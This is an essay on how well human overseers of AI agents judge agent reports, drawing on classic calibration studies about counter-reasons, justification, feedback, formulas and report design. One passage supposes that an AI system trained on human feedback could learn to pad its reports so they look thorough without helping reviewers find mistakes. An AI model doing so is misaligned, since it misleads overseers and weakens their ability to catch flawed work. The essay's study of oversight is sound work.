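A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 30% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of flaws will get past both. But if they read the same report and find the same passages persuasive, they may miss many of the same flaws, and in the worst case 30% will still get past both. A reviewer who starts from the original task and the finished work, without the agent's report, is more likely to make independent mistakes.

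The classic experiments look too optimistic as a guide to AI oversight because an AI system under review writes its own report, while the past-performance charts given to horse-racing handicappers weren't designed to win their approval. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that training may reinforce poor oversight. If people reward reports for looking thorough, a system could learn to add detail whether or not it helps anyone find mistakes.

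Even an honest system can't report an error it hasn't detected. Once the apartment-hunting agent was searching in the wrong town, every price it compared and every filter it applied depended on that mistake. A long trace would contain many accurate statements that seemed to support one another, like the redundant cues a judge mistakes for independent evidence.

No study described here has tested all four premises together. Such a study would give overseers entirely true reports with the same decisive facts but varying amounts of redundant detail. The overseers would state the probability that the work was sound, then approve it, reject it or investigate further, with real consequences for mistakes. The flaws should also be rare. Half of the cases were flawed in the controlled web-agent study and in the experiments by Hossain and Chen and their colleagues, which may have kept overseers more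 alert than they would be in a job where nearly every request is harmless.

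## What narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy?

Lowering a judge's confidence, raising their accuracy, or doing both can narrow the gap. Researchers have tried to change how people reason about a case, how well they know their own record, and whether they or a formula combine the cues. They have also changed the report itself. Most of the tests used students answering quiz questions or making predictions, and only a few involved people checking an AI system's work.

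### Listing reasons against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested a way to counter people's habit of favouring evidence for their own answer. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For ten more questions, they had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both options before choosing, which took about three minutes per question.

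Listing reasons narrowed the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, while accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from better answers, but the rise in accuracy wasn't statistically significant and may have been partly luck.

The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Another 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Everyone also answered 30 questions without giving reasons.

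| Reasons requested | Accuracy, without → with reasons | Average confidence, without → with reasons | Overconfidence (points), without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| One against | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

Only the people who gave a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated. Even for them, the fall in overconfidence was small and could have been due to chance. Many also found the task hard, and the researchers excluded 11 people from the analysis for writing mostly supporting reasons. People who wrote one supporting and one opposing reason often used the opposing reason only to qualify the supporting one.

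Writing down opposing reasons didn't make people weigh them properly. In the first experiment, volunteers rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but at about zero with the strength of the first reason against it. The exercise seems to have lowered people's confidence in general without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

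The benefit also hasn't appeared reliably in other studies. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, note that Fischhoff and MacGregor found no benefit in a forecasting task, and that other researchers failed to repeat the result in unpublished studies. An overseer could easily write down the best reason to reject a piece of work before approving it, but experiments with quiz questions can't show whether that would help.

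### Having to justify a judgement

People might be more careful if they expect to explain themselves. In *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, Ruscio (2000) asked 112 students to use personality test scores to predict how antisocial 100 men were, on a scale from 0 to 19. For each man, the students gave a best estimate and a range meant to contain the true score 75% of the time. Half of the students expected to justify their approach to other participants afterwards in a recorded discussion.

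The typical student's ranges contained the true score only 38% of the time, an overconfidence of 37 percentage points. Students who expected to have to justify themselves were less overconfident, but only when all their cues were good predictors. When Ruscio added weak cues, this expectation made no clear difference to overconfidence, and it didn't affect accuracy in either case. This is discouraging for oversight, because a long trace usually contains many weak cues.

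### Knowing one's own record

Learning the right answers doesn't necessarily cure overconfidence. In the first experiment by Sieck and Arkes, students used five facts about a person, including age and political party, to predict whether that person thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. Some students learned the right answer after each of the first 120 cases. On the next 60 cases, they were 13 points overconfident, compared with 15 for students who got no feedback, a difference that could be due to chance.

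Feedback may have failed because a sensible prediction about a stranger's opinion can still be wrong, so people learn little from one error. A programmer who sees that his code ignored refunds knows what he got wrong, which may be why participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more defects after seeing their results.

People learn more from a summary that compares their confidence with their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people such a summary after each of 11 sessions of 200 judgements. Almost all the improvement came after the first session. For the 12 people whose results Koriat and colleagues cite, overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

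*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared this kind of feedback with teaching people about the subject. In the study, 84 students saw slides of artworks and judged which of two periods each came from. One group then received feedback on its calibration, another heard a lecture on art history, and a third received no training. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

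| Slides | Training | Accuracy, before → after | Overconfidence (points), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | 58.2% → 60.4% | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Hard | Calibration feedback | 56.2% → 58.3% | 18.8 → 10.6 |
| Hard | Art history lecture | 57.0% → 71.4% | 17.6 → 18.4 |
| Easy | None | 74.8% → 79.4% | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Easy | Calibration feedback | 72.6% → 74.6% | 4.2 → −2.2 |
| Easy | Art history lecture | 73.9% → 81.1% | 4.1 → 11.2 |

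On the hard slides, overconfidence fell by about eight points in the group that received calibration feedback. It fell by two points in the untrained group, so the feedback probably accounted for about six points of the reduction.

The lecture's accurate, useful information made people much better at the task. But on the easy slides, their confidence rose by about 14 points and their accuracy by only seven, as the weaker claim predicts. The hard-easy effect predicts the opposite, so it can't explain this result. Overseers who learn more about a field may therefore catch more mistakes but still need separate feedback on their confidence.

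Calibration training can also make people too cautious. In 2024, Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts (*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*). The three-to-four-hour course includes repeated tests with feedback and teaches the "premortem", in which people assume their answer is wrong and explain why. The analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities before and after the course.

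Averaged over all the questions, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1 after the course, but that average combines two opposite errors. When they gave ranges, the analysts were overconfident at first and improved a great deal. On true-or-false questions they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training mainly lowered confidence and did not teach analysts when to be confident. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

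Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts in which the analysts were underconfident, especially where they were probably under strong pressure to account for their judgements. A course designed to correct the overconfidence that Heuer feared could make these analysts' forecasts less useful.

Shorter training may help a little. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games. Less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The study was exploratory and compared students who were matched on similarity.

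These effects may be too small to change an overseer's decision. An overseer who should approve only when she is more than 90% confident will still approve if training lowers her confidence by six points, from 97% to 91%.

Before an organisation can show overseers how their confidence compares with their accuracy, it also needs a record of both. It could create one by mixing finished work whose flaws it already knows into the work they review, then share the results with them. None of these training studies tried this with people overseeing AI.

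### Letting a formula combine the cues

A formula applies the same weights to every case, while a person's weighting may change with tiredness, boredom or the last case they saw. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) compared human judges with several kinds of formula that add up weighted cues. In one task, the judges predicted graduate students' grades from ten scores, including test results and ratings by other students. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

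| Task | Judges | Formula copying each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

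The formulas that copied the judges' own ratings did better than the judges in all five tasks, although they used no information that the judges lacked. Suppose each rating consists of the formula's result plus a random slip that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then

judge's correlation with outcomes = formula's correlation with outcomes × consistency

where consistency is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula's results. Ruscio's students had a typical consistency of 0.91. If a student's own formula would have correlated at 0.44 with the outcomes, slips would have reduced the student's correlation to 0.91 × 0.44 = 0.40. The loss is larger for less consistent judges, as Slovic's handicappers were when they had more variables.

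Dawes at first thought the copies worked because they captured the judge's expertise without the slips. He then had an assistant generate 10,000 formulas for each task, with weights that were random except that each had the correct sign, positive or negative. On average, these formulas did at least as well as the judges in every task. Choosing relevant cues and applying them consistently apparently matters more than finding the ideal weights.

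If researchers know the outcomes of enough past cases, they can fit a formula that helps people predict new ones and, by giving a probability, judge how confident to be. Sieck and Arkes's equation was right in 74% of new cases. Some students could see its answer and probability by clicking a button, but they were right only 65% of the time because they often ignored it. In the first experiment, students looked at the equation in 43% of cases if they had received no feedback and in 30% if they had.

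The students also greatly overestimated how often they were right to disagree with the equation. Those without feedback thought they had been right in 61% of those cases, and those with feedback thought 49%, but both groups had been right only about a quarter of the time. Experts can be just as reluctant to rely on a formula. Sieck and Arkes describe an accurate formula for diagnosing a type of heart disease, which doctors in one emergency room used for only 2.8% of patients once it became optional.

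Better knowledge of their own record persuaded some students to use the equation. In one experiment, showing students a bar chart of their confidence and accuracy had no effect. In the next, students had to recall both figures and state how far they should adjust their confidence. They then looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for students without this training, and were overconfident by 6 points instead of 10. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, so the difference came from accuracy, which was 68% with the training and 64% without it.

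If nobody knows the outcomes of past cases, people can still agree on the relevant cues and weight them equally, or use a formula that imitates an experienced judge. These methods can rank cases, but they can't establish that a case with a certain score has an 80% chance of success. All of the formulas need information that can be expressed as numbers, and higher values of each cue must consistently predict either better or worse outcomes. A formula for AI work could include the number of failed steps or missing sources. If an agent searched for apartments in the wrong town, the formula wouldn't detect this error unless someone had thought to include a comparison of the requested town with the one searched.

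Some combinations of human and AI judgement have already worked in oversight. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked whether AI-written statements were factually correct. Combining their ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than relying on either alone. This improves the final verdict but doesn't necessarily correct the human rater's confidence.

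### Changing what the report contains

Removing weak cues can make people more accurate. All of Ruscio's students received the same two good cues. Some also received two more good cues, and others received three or six weak ones. Predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.42 among students who had only good cues and at 0.34 among those who also had weak ones. Ruscio had told the students which cues were weak, yet 19 of the 53 who received weak cues seemed to weight every cue about equally.

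Students' confidence also matched their accuracy best when they had four good predictors, less well when they had two, and worst when they had those two plus weak cues. So a longer report can improve calibration if the added items are diagnostic. Labelling weak items as weak may not be enough to stop readers from using them.

The kind of help people get when checking AI output also matters. When Jain and colleagues showed people an AI assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied too much on the assistant. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs, so it seems reasonable for a report to present the evidence before any verdict.

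A report can also show uncertainty by naming an alternative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure, only 46 of which it had answered correctly. People who saw the model's two leading candidate answers were more accurate than people who had no such help, by 17.4 points on the questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. The 5.3-point difference could be due to chance, so the display didn't clearly help people correct the model's mistakes, but it didn't clearly cause them to copy those mistakes either.

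Other ways of stating uncertainty have had mixed results. Steyvers and colleagues found better calibration when an explanation's wording matched the model's own probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues found that displaying probabilities didn't help students with logic questions.

No published study seems to have tested a report that states specifically what its evidence cannot show. A general warning probably won't do much. When Fischhoff and Slovic warned people that a task might be impossible, their confidence fell only slightly, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were still confident after reading that the supplied checks were basic. A specific statement, such as "no test included a refund", might work better because the overseer would know what to check. But the agent or its developers would have to know about the gap to report it.

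Shorter reports may omit the decisive fact, which is a serious objection to them. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved far more unsafe actions when they saw only a brief description. Ruscio could safely leave out weak cues because he already knew how well each one predicted the outcome. But an overseer rarely knows in advance which step of a trace will reveal a flaw, and an agent that hasn't detected its own mistake is unlikely to identify that step either.

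Whether a shorter report helps depends on how often it keeps the decisive fact and how much easier it makes that fact to notice. Suppose overseers notice the fact 40% of the time in a full log, which always contains it, and 80% of the time in a short report that includes it. Overseers then catch more flaws with the short report if it includes the fact in over half of cases. At 70%, they catch 0.7 × 80% = 56% of flaws, but at 30%, they catch only 24%.

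Designers can reduce the risk by organising a report around the user's requirements instead of the agent's account of its work, and by keeping the full log easy to access. They can also state what the relevant facts mean together, as Hossain and colleagues did on their most successful screen. An organisation could have someone read the full log for a random sample of approved work and count how often the short report left out a decisive fact. Overseers can't find these omissions from the short reports alone, because a report that lacks the decisive fact may look just like a report on sound work.
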